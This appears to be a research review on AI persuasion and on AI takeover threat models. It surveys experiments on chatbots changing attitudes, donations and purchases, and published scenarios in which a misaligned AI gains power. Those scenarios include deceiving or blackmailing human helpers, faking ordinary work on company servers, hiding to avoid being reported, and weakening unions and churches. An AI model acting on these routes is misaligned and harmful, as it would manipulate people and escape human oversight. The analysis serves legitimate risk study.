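| Effect, compared with a neutral chat | Straight after the conversation | At the follow-up |
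|---|---|---|
| AI on policy attitudes | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders on policy attitudes | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not detectable |
| AI on donations | 21.3 pp | Not detectable |
| Canvassers on donations | 6.6 pp | Not detectable |

The attitude figures cover only the conversations that people rated again, so they differ slightly from those for the whole sample. About a seventh of the AI's effect on attitudes remained after ten months. Participants are therefore unlikely to have only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since people would have little reason to keep doing that for so long.

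The donation result is less certain than the table suggests. The control group started with only 341 people, so even in the original experiment the margin of error on the AI's effect was nearly five percentage points either way. A lasting effect of two or three pence could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers also had not registered a plan for the follow-up in advance.

It makes little difference that an attitude fades if the persuader needs only one action and can get it during the conversation. A signature stays on the petition after the signer has lost interest, and the charity keeps its 21p. Fading matters more for enlistment, because a recruit has to keep choosing it through weeks of tests and paperwork.

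A persuader could also talk to people again. The closest evidence comes from *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of shopping choices that assigned 576 Americans to a spoken conversation with one of four animated characters, a typed conversation with a chatbot, or no conversation. The characters were a beluga whale, an ordinary woman, and imitations of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson. About two months later, people in the whale group still chose products with less packaging more often than people who had had no conversation, by about 0.66 out of four choices.

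That comparison included only the half of participants who came back, and some of them had talked to their character again in between. The whale was also not clearly better than the other characters. The study leaves open whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research.

### Choosing books, shampoo and charities

Persuasion should work especially well when an act takes no more effort or money than its alternative. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 regular ebook readers, who each chose a book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the catalog as "sponsored" products.

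When people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about the rate expected by chance. The figure was 26.8% when a chatbot listed those books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to push them. Only 22.3% of that last group noticed any bias.

When people were warned and the sponsored books were labeled, the figure was 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made its influence harder to notice but also weaker, with the figure at 40.7%.

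Participants then had the option of swapping their book for one dollar, and about a third kept the book. The chatbot had changed which book people took, but the share who kept theirs did not differ reliably between people it had steered and people who had searched for themselves. The researchers had expected conversations with the chatbot to make people more willing to keep their books. They interpret the result as a sign of real conviction, because people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have swapped its choice for the dollar. That is reasonable, but most people in every group took the dollar.

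When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade and by about one point in the search group. Most people who had kept a book still kept it.

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn also found that conversations changed people's choices but not their willingness to make sacrifices. Immediately after the conversations, all four characters increased the number of low-packaging products people picked, by 0.4 to 0.6 out of four. The products in each pair had the same price, and nobody bought anything. None of the characters made people more willing to donate to a climate cause or share information about climate change.

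The text chatbot in that study had no effect, even on product choices. This is consistent with the petition experiments, where text worked well, because the AIs in those experiments pressed people to take one particular action, while this chatbot held a neutral, everyday conversation about sustainability.

In Caffier and colleagues' two experiments, appeals by an AI received an average of 14.2% and 13.3% of the ten-cent bonus, compared with 12.7% and 10.5% for appeals by human writers. The advantage is small. Because everybody saw both kinds of appeal, the results show how people divided their money between charities, not whether the AI made anyone more generous.

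An AI's manner seems to matter less than one might expect. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked to a fundraising chatbot with one of eight personalities. They then divided an imaginary €10 between the chatbot's fictional charity and a charity of their own choice. The chatbot's overall personality had no effect on the division. People found the pessimistic versions less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to give them more. An AI that people like less may therefore still get more out of them, but this is only a hint, because the money was imaginary and the study had no comparison group that skipped the conversation.

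*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, covers the widest range of settings. In it, 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India discussed public policy, finance or health with an AI that had a hidden goal. They then faced two tests of commitment, one involving money. The AI could change both beliefs and behavior, but its success varied by country and topic. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was.

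This is another reason not to read too much into the petition figures, which come from one country and mostly from good causes.

### Small stakes and paid time

In nearly all of these experiments, participants risked very little. The researchers had usually given them the money a few minutes earlier, and people probably part with a windfall more easily than with their wages. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, participants gave away 71% of their ten cents, but few people would give away that share of a month's pay. When AppcoUK raised money for Save the Children outside the laboratory, its 22,583 donors gave an average of about £36, presumably from their own pockets, which is more than any AI in these experiments had to ask for.

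The first petition experiment provides a limited test of higher stakes, because the researchers varied the bonus at random. The AI raised donations by 8p overall, or 4.9% of the average bonus. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, it raised them by 12p, or roughly 4%. The effect was therefore similar relative to the bonus when more money was involved, though even £4 is a small sum.

A bigger limitation may be that participants were paid for their attention. They earned about £12 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation about Save the Children cost about £2 and raised an extra 21p. Each extra signature in the second petition experiment took about five seven-minute conversations, or £7 of participants' time. Someone who gets an unexpected message from a chatbot can delete it, as people may have done with the vaccination texts that failed in the field. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting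 people to engage may be the main bottleneck in using AI to change behavior, more than finding the right technique.

Payment may have affected the signatures too. Participants could decline, but some may have felt that the researchers wanted them to sign. Giving a campaign a real name and email address is a stronger sign of willingness than ticking a box, though it doesn't rule this out.

Everyone had agreed to take part in a study, which most targets of persuasion have not, and people who volunteer for conversations with strangers may be easier to influence than those who avoid them. Participants in the petition experiments also did not know that the AI was trying to get their signature, and in the contest with the canvassers nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Knowing these things might have made them warier, but the book experiment suggests that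 it would not have made much difference, since more than half of the readers who had received a warning still took a sponsored book.

### Acts these experiments did not test

None of these experiments recorded how people voted or whether they got vaccinated or attended a demonstration. Hackenburg and colleagues name vaccination, news consumption and dieting as behaviors that still need testing. In the paper on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues add choice of candidate, large or recurring donations and compliance with public health policy.

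The acts also came straight after the conversation, usually on the same screen. A participant who agreed to sign a petition had only to open another page, while a woman who tells a chatbot on Monday that she will march on Saturday has five days to forget or change her mind. The experiments therefore show that a conversation with an AI can get people to act immediately, but they provide little evidence about what people do later.

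Researchers could study votes and marches by following people after they talk to an AI and checking turnout records or attendance. They could not do this for acts that seriously harm the participant or someone else. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in such an experiment would be indefensible, so they used milder stand-ins. Evidence about dangerous acts will have to come from real incidents, or from older research in which people wrongly believed they were doing harm.

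## What would a misaligned AI need people to do?

No experiment has tested whether an AI can talk people into crimes, enlistment or years of loyal service. How much that matters depends on whether a misaligned AI would need people to do any of these things. In the best-known accounts of how AI systems could take power, a few people might knowingly help, but most only have to use the systems, keep them running or fail to stop them. None of these accounts depends on a mass movement supporting the AI.

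### A ladder of compliance

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists four ways an AI might get people to work for it: payment, promises, persuasion and coercion. The political scientist Gene Sharp, who studied how populations resist their rulers, instead sorted help by who provides it. His *Social Power and Political Freedom* (1980) distinguishes a ruler's paid "helpers" and agents from the general population.

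Neither ranks kinds of help by how much they require of people. The ladder of compliance below does, but the ordering is this report's own, and its entries are rough judgments about what each grade would usually involve.

| Grade | How many people | For how long | Risk to them | What they must know | Must their attitudes change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not objecting or not noticing | Everyone able to stop the AI, from a few overseers to a whole electorate | Until they can no longer stop it | None at first | Nothing | No |
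| 2. Relying on the AI's advice and granting it access | One well-placed official, or millions of users | Months or years | Little that they can see | That the AI is useful | Not if they already find it useful |
| 3. Unwitting help | One to thousands | Minutes to years | Little that they know of | Their own task | No |
| 4. Lawful paid work knowingly done for an AI | A few to thousands | Hours to years | Low | That the client is an AI | Only if they object to working for one |
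| 5. Knowingly breaking rules or laws for it | One to dozens | A single act, or several | Dismissal or prison | That the act is forbidden | Not if money or threats are enough |
| 6. Lasting loyalty at personal risk | A few to hundreds | Years | Prison, injury or death | Whom they serve, and some version of the aim | Usually |
| 7. Coordinated action by large numbers | Thousands to millions | A day to years | Almost none for voting, death for fighting | What to do, when and with whom | Often, unless they already agree or are following orders |

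People already give one another all of these kinds of help. In countries with opt-out organ donation, most people become donors by doing nothing. Barings, a London bank, let Nick Leeson trade in Singapore and also run the office that settled his trades. He used this access to hide his losses, which reached £827 million and destroyed the bank in 1995. His managers trusted him because he seemed to be making them money, though they did not share his aims.

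Large numbers of people can help with a project without knowing its purpose. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, young women watched dials and turned knobs on machines that separated uranium for the atomic bomb. Most of them learned what they had been making only after the bombing of Hiroshima. A tobacco lobbyist, by contrast, does lawful work for a known client, but could do it well without wanting anyone to smoke. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the tobacco industry's decades-long use of its money to influence both policy and public attitudes.

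Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Kim Philby of Britain's MI6 both betrayed their colleagues to Moscow, Ames mainly for money and Philby because he believed in communism. Help like Philby's is harder to obtain because belief can't be bought, but an agent who believes in the cause is less likely to switch sides for a better offer. The Rwandan genocide is an example of coordinated action by large numbers of people. Roughly half a million took part, if Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates are right.

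The order is loose, because an action that requires more people can place less of a burden on each of them. Someone who votes for a policy that an AI favors takes part in coordinated action at almost no risk, while Ames risked life in prison. It may also be harder to keep a million people from objecting for ten years than to get one person to break a rule.

The same job can also belong to different grades, depending on what the worker knows. Suppose an AI wants a warehouse for its servers. It could pose as a trading firm and hire a man to sign the lease, which would make his help unwitting. Or it could tell him it is an AI and pay him to sign. If the law forbids AIs to rent property, he would then be breaking it knowingly. An AI that wants to avoid being refused or reported has reason to choose the version in which he knows least.

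### What the published scenarios require

The scenario that needs the fewest people comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers" that could hack computers, manipulate people, make a fortune and design new weapons. In one version, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI emails its designs to laboratories that make DNA to order. It then gets one person to mix the vials they send back, by paying, blackmailing or fooling him. The laboratory staff don't know they are helping, and neither does the person who mixes the vials if he has been fooled.

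The AI needs so little human help only because it can do so much by itself. Carlsmith points out that developing a technology can take laboratories, workers and physical experiments. If the AI's first design failed and it had to test a hundred more, it would need many more helpers for much longer.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky bases his argument on how many copies of an AI could run, without assuming that the AI is much smarter than people. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for a year each.

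People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can operate safely. He describes several ways to get one, including these:

- Human allies rent servers and acquire property in their own names. The AIs might recruit them through deception, blackmail or a sincere promise to treat them better after a takeover.
- The AIs stay on a company's servers and fake the signs of ordinary work, while really using the machines for themselves.

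The first way probably needs a few people who break rules or stay loyal, while the second needs only a company that doesn't notice. AIs that already operated military drones might instead defend territory themselves, or make a deal with a government for help. Once the AIs have a headquarters, people might help build robots without knowing that the robots contain hidden controls. Karnofsky also suggests that AIs could threaten political leaders or chief executives, whose cooperation might be more useful than that of thousands of other people.

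Most of the human help in his account comes earlier, when people build huge numbers of AIs and give them work throughout the economy because it is profitable. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs would coordinate against humanity. If some of them reported the others, a company would be much more likely to notice.

Carlsmith likewise expects an AI to gain its position mainly by being useful. He compares such systems to chimpanzees engineered to be cleverer than people, which design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment. During a pandemic, even someone who knew that the chimpanzees might seize power if they got the chance would find it hard to keep them shut in the laboratory. People who did not favor rule by chimpanzees could still let them out because they wanted the vaccine.

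But he doesn't assume that the AI would succeed, and calls the step from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial". People might notice an AI opening a bitcoin wallet and shut it down. Factories and laboratories are hard to hide, and a frightening incident could lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans. His scenario therefore depends heavily on people not acting, possibly after several warnings. They might not act because the AI behaves well until it is too late to resist, or because companies and governments that see the danger keep using AI to stay ahead of their rivals.

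Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control without any AI plotting to take it. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that let AI make decisions. Wages, which now make up about 60% of the US economy, shrink as AI replaces workers, so people lose influence as customers too. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Each step is an ordinary purchase or policy, and it requires only that people rely on AI and fail to object effectively.

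Some people would object, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push them aside, and companies that profit from AI to spend some of that money on changing policy and public opinion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies and governments still needed people, workers and citizens would keep much of their bargaining power.

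In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider people who use AI to seize power for themselves. A general planning a coup today needs officers and soldiers to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to him could do their work, he might need hardly anyone. Such plotters knowingly break the law for their own ends, and a misaligned AI would need them only to rely on it. One commenter on the paper argues that they would have trouble checking what the AI was doing, because most people who could help oversee it would oppose the coup. The AI might then keep the power it had seized for them.

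Winning over the public could help an AI in any of these scenarios. Carlsmith mentions that an AI might steer political debate, support particular candidates or spread mistrust so that people cannot organize a response. But in all five accounts, most people contribute by carrying on as usual.

The gap between attitudes and behavior helps an AI that needs people not to act. For example, a woman who distrusts AI might intend to write to her representative about it but never do so. A survey would count her as an opponent, even though she has done nothing to stop the AI.

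### What rulers need from their subjects

An AI that had taken power would still have to hold on to it. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, argued that rulers have no power of their own. They get it from six sources:

- authority, meaning that people accept their right to rule
- the number of people who obey and assist them
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- psychological and ideological factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared faith
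- material resources, including property, money and transport
- the ability to punish

All six depend on cooperation. Even punishment does, because police and soldiers have to carry it out. If enough people refuse for long enough, the ruler loses power. This is roughly what happened in Germany in March 1920, when rebel troops occupied Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Officials refused to work for him, millions of workers went on strike, and he gave up within a week.

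If Sharp is right, an AI that ruled a country would need obedience from a great many people, but most of them would only have to keep working and not resist. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (Martin, 1989) lists the reasons Sharp gave for obedience: habit, fear of punishment, moral obligation, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference and lack of self-confidence. Only moral obligation and identification involve much approval of the ruler, so an unpopular AI could still rely on the rest.

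Disapproval alone would not threaten a misaligned AI. Martin explains that in Sharp's theory, grumbling and alienation do not endanger a ruler unless people also refuse to cooperate. Sharp adds that the refusal must be widespread and continue despite punishment. It also requires organizations that can act independently, such as unions, churches and town governments, because a ruler can deal with isolated people one by one. An AI that wanted to stay in power might therefore gain more from weakening such organizations than from improving its approval rating.

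Martin objects that the theory works best when there is an obvious oppressor, and that it doesn't adequately cover the systems people live in. If all the employees of a factory walked out to start their own, they would lack the land and machines, the police would evict them from anyone else's property, and the factory could hire other people. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone is both a boss and a subordinate, so it is hard to say who rules.

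This objection applies especially to gradual disempowerment, where there is no single leader like Kapp for people to disobey. A clerk who refuses to use her employer's AI may lose her job without taking any noticeable power from anyone. Martin also argues that people can resist more easily if they can feed and shelter themselves without outside help. Striking against an AI would be painful for people in a city that relies on it to run food deliveries.

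Activists have taken up Sharp's theory enthusiastically, but Martin (2013) reports in *The Politics of Gene Sharp* that few academics have paid it much attention.

### Can machines replace the helpers?

By Sharp's argument, people have power over a ruler only if the ruler needs them. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue rather than their citizens' taxes. These governments can ignore most of their citizens as long as they keep the army and the elite loyal. But they still need soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

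Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove even this dependence. Taxes on AI companies would replace taxes on wages, AI systems would do the work of officials, and automated weapons and surveillance would do much of the work of soldiers and police. A strike like the one in 1920 would accomplish little, because the government could run without the strikers. An AI that controlled such a state would no longer need loyal followers or many obedient subjects.

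An AI that replaced officials and soldiers would still depend on people to run the power plants and to make the spare parts for its computers. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that in anything like today's world, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. The specialized chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and replacing them involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever created.

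In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems that, together with the mines, factories and robots they control, could keep growing in number if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

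They disagree mainly about three obstacles:

- **Robot bodies.** Lee thinks that robots' hands are far less capable than human hands, and that robots break down too often to be worth using widely. Even after somebody builds a good prototype, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million or more that would be needed. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them, which is improving.
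- **Unwritten knowledge.** If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, Lee says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this work beforehand, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.
- **Scattered jobs.** Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors and fix whatever breaks at a mine in Chile. Lee expects robots to do 99% of many such jobs while still needing a person nearby for the last 1%. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of them.

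Cotra also says AI systems much smarter than people might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

An AI that tried to become self-sufficient might also attract attention. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see an ordinary robot industry being built and attack it before it was finished, and that until then they could cut off the AI's electricity. But Karnofsky thinks an AI headquarters could be hard to identify, since it would officially belong to people and might be underground. Even if people knew about it, they might hesitate to attack it once it was well armed.

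Self-sufficiency matters most if the AI intends to kill everyone. An AI that only wants control could depend on people for a very long time, as every human ruler has. The staff of a power station might dislike the AI and still keep the turbines running, because they want their wages and the same electricity supplies their homes and the local hospital. To use the AI's dependence against it, many of them would have to act together, and they would have to cut off power to its servers alone or accept cutting off everyone else too.

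Before AI became fully self-sufficient, it might direct people who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical work robots cannot. Cotra suggests a few thousand people, alongside millions of robots, might be enough to support a large population of AIs. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, though he is unsure of the number. He agrees that such a society could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, but he doubts that the people in it would accept their instructions.

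## What changes behavior without changing minds?

An AI that needs people to act may not have to convince them first. Attitudes only partly determine what people do, so someone who can change the other causes of behavior may not need to change attitudes. A woman who supports a ban on new coal mines may miss a march for it because she can't get there. A free bus could get her there without changing her opinions. It might also bring her neighbor, who has no view on coal but wants a day in the city.

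### Comparing the targets

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) collected meta-analyses of attempts to change behavior, mostly in health, the environment, work and education. It sorted the attempts by what each one set out to change, which it called the target. The table gives the average odds ratio for 11 of the 16 targets. The last column applies that ratio to an act that 10% of people would have performed without the intervention.

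| Target | Example | Average odds ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and administrative sanctions | Banning smoking in public places | 0.80 | 8% |
| Knowledge | Lessons on climate change | 1.11 | 11% |
| General attitudes | Mass-media health campaigns | 1.35 | 13% |
| Beliefs | Messages about what to expect from a behavior | 1.43 | 14% |
| Monitors and reminders | Phone apps that promote exercise | 1.90 | 17% |
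| Attitudes to a specific act | Discussing the benefits of changing a behavior | 2.09 | 19% |
| Descriptive norms (what other people do) | Comparing a household's energy use with its neighbors' | 2.20 | 20% |
| Material incentives | Paying people $24 to get vaccinated | 2.47 | 22% |
| Social support | Groups that help members exercise | 2.53 | 22% |
| Habits | Training people to resist tempting food | 2.65 | 23% |
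| Access | Vaccination sites close to people's homes | 4.89 | 35% |

Albarracín and colleagues call any effect below 1.44 negligible, which covers the first four rows.

A general attitude is like the woman's opinion of the ban, and an attitude to a specific act is like her opinion of going to the march. Converted to standardized effects, the averages are about 0.17 for programs aimed at general attitudes and 0.41 for those aimed at attitudes to a specific act. The second figure somewhat overstates the effect of attitudes, because those programs usually work on norms and confidence as well.

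General attitudes correlate with behavior fairly well, even though campaigns to change them achieve little. Albarracín and colleagues suggest that people may report attitudes that justify what they already do. They also cite school programs that try to raise grades by teaching students that they can improve their abilities with effort. In experiments that changed this belief, academic performance rose by a d of only 0.04. Students don't fully control their grades, however, so this is a harsher test than asking whether someone will sign a petition.

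The ranking is less solid than a single table suggests. Each average combines different behaviors, so the gap between access and knowledge partly reflects which behaviors researchers studied under each heading. Access includes taxes on alcohol, which greatly reduced drinking (odds ratio 5.92), and small business loans to women, which had no noticeable effect on their control over household spending. The review lists pollution taxes as a sanction, though they work by raising a price, as alcohol taxes do. Sanctions had a low average effect, but some succeeded, such as vaccine mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Albarracín and colleagues want more trials that test several targets on the same behavior.

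Access also includes defaults, meaning what happens if a person does nothing. The review reports an effect of 0.68 for making organ donation the default on a form. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, that would raise the share of donors from 10% to about 27%. The share in opt-out countries is about 90%, so either national laws set much stronger defaults than the ones in the studies, or those countries differ in other ways.

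### Letters about the neighbors

Social pressure can work on people who have not changed their opinion of what they are being pressed to do. In a standard economic model, a person votes if:

pB + D > C

In one model of turnout, a citizen votes if pB + D > C, where p is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is what she gains if her side wins, D is what she gets from the act of voting, and C is the time and effort it takes. Since p is almost zero, she votes only if D exceeds C. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) splits D into the satisfaction of doing one's duty and the approval or disapproval of others. The second part matters more if she expects others to find out whether she voted. A letter could raise that expectation without changing her views on duty, parties or candidates.

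An experiment in Michigan tested the effect of letters on turnout in the August 2006 primary. Each of four groups of about 20,000 households got a different letter 11 days before the vote, and another 99,999 households got none. All four letters told people to do their civic duty and vote.

| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% |
| Told recipients that researchers would study their turnout | 32.2% |
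| Listed the household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| Listed the household's record and its neighbors' records | 37.8% |

The last two letters also promised an updated chart after the election. The neighbors letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, about as much as a visit from a canvasser. Each letter cost 30 cents, which came to $1.93 per extra vote, compared with roughly $20 per extra vote for canvassing.

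An increase from 29.7% to 37.8% is an odds ratio of about 1.44, which is on the border between negligible and small on Albarracín and colleagues' scale. Yet no randomized experiment had found a larger effect from mail, and the mailing brought out about 3,100 extra voters. The label "negligible" is therefore a poor guide to whether an effect matters to someone who wants votes. Even the average odds ratio for general attitudes, 1.35, would have raised turnout in Michigan to about 36%.

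The letter had roughly the same effect on people's underlying inclination to vote whether they had voted often or rarely in the past. But the researchers left out everyone who skipped the 2004 general election and households likely to prefer the Democratic primary, where little was at stake. Just 17.7% of Michigan's registered voters took part in the primary they studied, and Gerber and colleagues could only speculate about the letter's effect in elections people care more about.

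According to J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarizes field experiments, the effect faded over time. Keane and Nickerson (2017) report that such letters raise turnout across a range of elections, but that many civic organizations are wary of sending them. Many of the Michigan households phoned to demand that the senders take them off the list, which gives these organizations some reason to be wary. A sender with no reputation to lose would worry less about such complaints.

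### If-then plans

Planning helps people who already want to act. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) distinguish a goal, such as "I want to go to the march", from an implementation intention, which specifies when, where and how to act on it. Someone with this goal might tell herself, "If it is nine o'clock on Saturday, then I will put on my boots and walk to the station." At nine o'clock, the time itself should prompt her, so she doesn't have to remember the march or weigh it against staying in.

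An early meta-analysis of 94 studies found that if-then plans (implementation intentions) improved people's success at reaching their goals by a d of 0.65. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions* reports that a later meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, which appeared online in 2024, pooled 642 tests and found a smaller average effect: 0.36 across all outcomes, including thoughts and feelings, and 0.27 for behavior alone. If half of a group would have acted without a plan, an effect of 0.27 would raise that share to about 61%.

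Publication bias may have inflated the average. One correction barely changed it, lowering it to 0.35, but another cut it to 0.15, which is still above zero (range 0.08 to 0.22). The results differ because the corrections rely on different assumptions about the missing studies, and nobody can check those assumptions directly.

Plans worked better when people were highly motivated, when the plans took the if-then form, and when people rehearsed them. So planning can help people act on attitudes they already have, but it gives an opponent of the ban no reason to march for it. The petition experiments fit this account of planning, since an AI that helped people plan got more signatures than one that gave them facts.

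### A soap opera in Rwanda

People may also act differently because their beliefs about what others do or approve of have changed. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) tested this with a Rwandan radio drama, *New Dawn*, ten years after the genocide. The drama follows two fictional communities whose quarrel over land ends in an attack. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace, while other characters explain how violence builds and how people recover from trauma.

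Paluck chose 12 communities, matched them in pairs, and randomly assigned one community in each pair to hear *New Dawn* and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Forty adults in each community, 480 in all, gathered every month for a year to hear four episodes at a time.

*New Dawn* tried to teach seven beliefs about violence, marriage and trauma, but none moved in the intended direction. Listeners became slightly less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma. But they were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, that it isn't naive to trust, and that people should talk about painful experiences. They were also less likely to say they would tell their children to marry within their own group. By Paluck's estimate, someone with a 50% chance of giving that advice would have had about a 40% chance after listening for a year.

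At the end of the year, the researchers gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes, and quietly noted how people decided who should keep them. In the health groups, someone typically suggested giving everything to the local authority, and the rest agreed. In the *New Dawn* groups, people often objected and proposed managing the stereo and cassettes themselves. Paluck counted seven dissenting opinions and seven comments about the group's ability to cooperate across the six *New Dawn* communities, compared with one of each across the six health communities.

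Those are small numbers, and arguing over a stereo is very different from refusing to join a massacre. Her questionnaire also doesn't clearly separate norms from beliefs, since "It is naive to trust" counts as a norm but could be a personal belief. Paluck herself can't say whether new norms changed what people did, or whether people saw their neighbors argue and concluded that arguing was now acceptable. Still, the study somewhat supports the idea that RTLM could have drawn people into the genocide without changing their opinion of Tutsi.

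### Nudges in journals and in government

Nudges, small changes to how choices are presented, seemed a cheap way to change behavior on a large scale. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) describes how early successes led hundreds of organizations worldwide to adopt such behavioral methods, and how later trials gave inconsistent results and smaller effects than expected.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) provides the most informative comparison. It covers all 126 trials run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments, and compares them with nudge trials in academic journals. The government trials included 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials.

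DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 70% of the difference arose because journals favor striking results, a problem that small studies make worse. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), most forecasters overestimated the effects of the government nudges, but people who design nudges for a living predicted them almost exactly.

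Researchers still dispute how much of the nudge effect is real. The 2022 reanalysis that Conner and Norman cite found no evidence of any effect, but it had to infer what was missing from the published record. The two nudge units had a complete record of their trials, and the average effect was clearly above zero. An effect of one or two points therefore seems a better guess than nine or none, at least for the kinds of nudges governments try. It would be a poor guess for a strong default or for a letter that reveals people's behavior to their neighbors.

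### What a system that only talks can use

An AI can use conversation alone to give facts, argue for an action, and help someone rehearse a skill or make a plan. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome*, a 2025 chapter by Albarracín and Zhou, proposes that facts are better suited to changing beliefs, while instructions, practice and information about what others do are better suited to changing behavior. It also predicts that a close match between method and goal will provoke resistance in people who already lean the other way, though researchers have tested little of this directly. An AI that can contact people again could also remind and encourage them. It could offer some of the support that a group gives, but it can't physically accompany anyone to an event such as a march.

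A chatbot could tell people what others do, truthfully or not, but a private chat is a weak way to establish a norm. Paluck points out that people who hear a program together learn that their neighbors have heard it too, and see how they react. Someone alone with a chatbot has only the chatbot's claims about what others do.

Beyond the message itself, the sender of the Michigan letter needs only voting records, which are public in that state, and a way to post letters. Rewards take money, and sanctions take the power to punish.

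Whoever sets the price, writes the form or runs the buses usually controls access and defaults. An AI that only talks can tell someone when the bus leaves, but can't provide one. This limits its influence when an act is difficult, but matters less when every option is equally easy, as in the ebook experiment, where a chatbot that pushed sponsored books got most readers to choose one.

Users and institutions can also simply give an AI control over people's surroundings. A user who lets an assistant book her travel and fill in her forms also lets it decide how easy many tasks are for her and what happens if she does nothing. A welfare office that lets an AI design its application process gives it the same kind of control for thousands of people.

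## Do people obey authorities who have not persuaded them?

People sometimes carry out orders that distress them, at least for an hour while the person giving them is in the room. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, most participants in the basic version gave what looked like dangerous electric shocks to a protesting stranger because a researcher told them to continue. In several other versions, most participants stopped early. Psychologists still disagree about whether those who continued were acting against their convictions, helping with research they believed in, or trusting that the shocks did no harm.

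### Milgram's procedure

Milgram advertised for volunteers to take part in an hour-long study of memory and learning. Each man arrived to find an experimenter in a lab coat and a second volunteer, who was really working for Milgram. The session then went as follows:

1. A rigged draw made the participant the "teacher" and the other man the "learner".
2. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.
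3. The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels described the shocks, from "Slight Shock" up to "Danger: Severe Shock", with only "XXX" above the last two switches.
4. The teacher tested the learner's memory for pairs of words. After each wrong answer, he had to give a shock one step stronger than the last.
5. The learner, who received no shocks, made planned mistakes and protested on cue. He demanded his release at 150 volts, later screamed, and finally stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.
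6. If the teacher objected, the experimenter had four set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended.

Milgram counted people as obedient only if they continued to the last shock level, 450 volts. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 did, about 500 times the rate psychiatrists had predicted from a description of the study. Many of those who continued sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter, so they don't seem to have been persuaded that they should.

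### Who continued and who stopped

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his handwritten records. The table shows the baseline and the most relevant variations.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25 of 40 | 63% |
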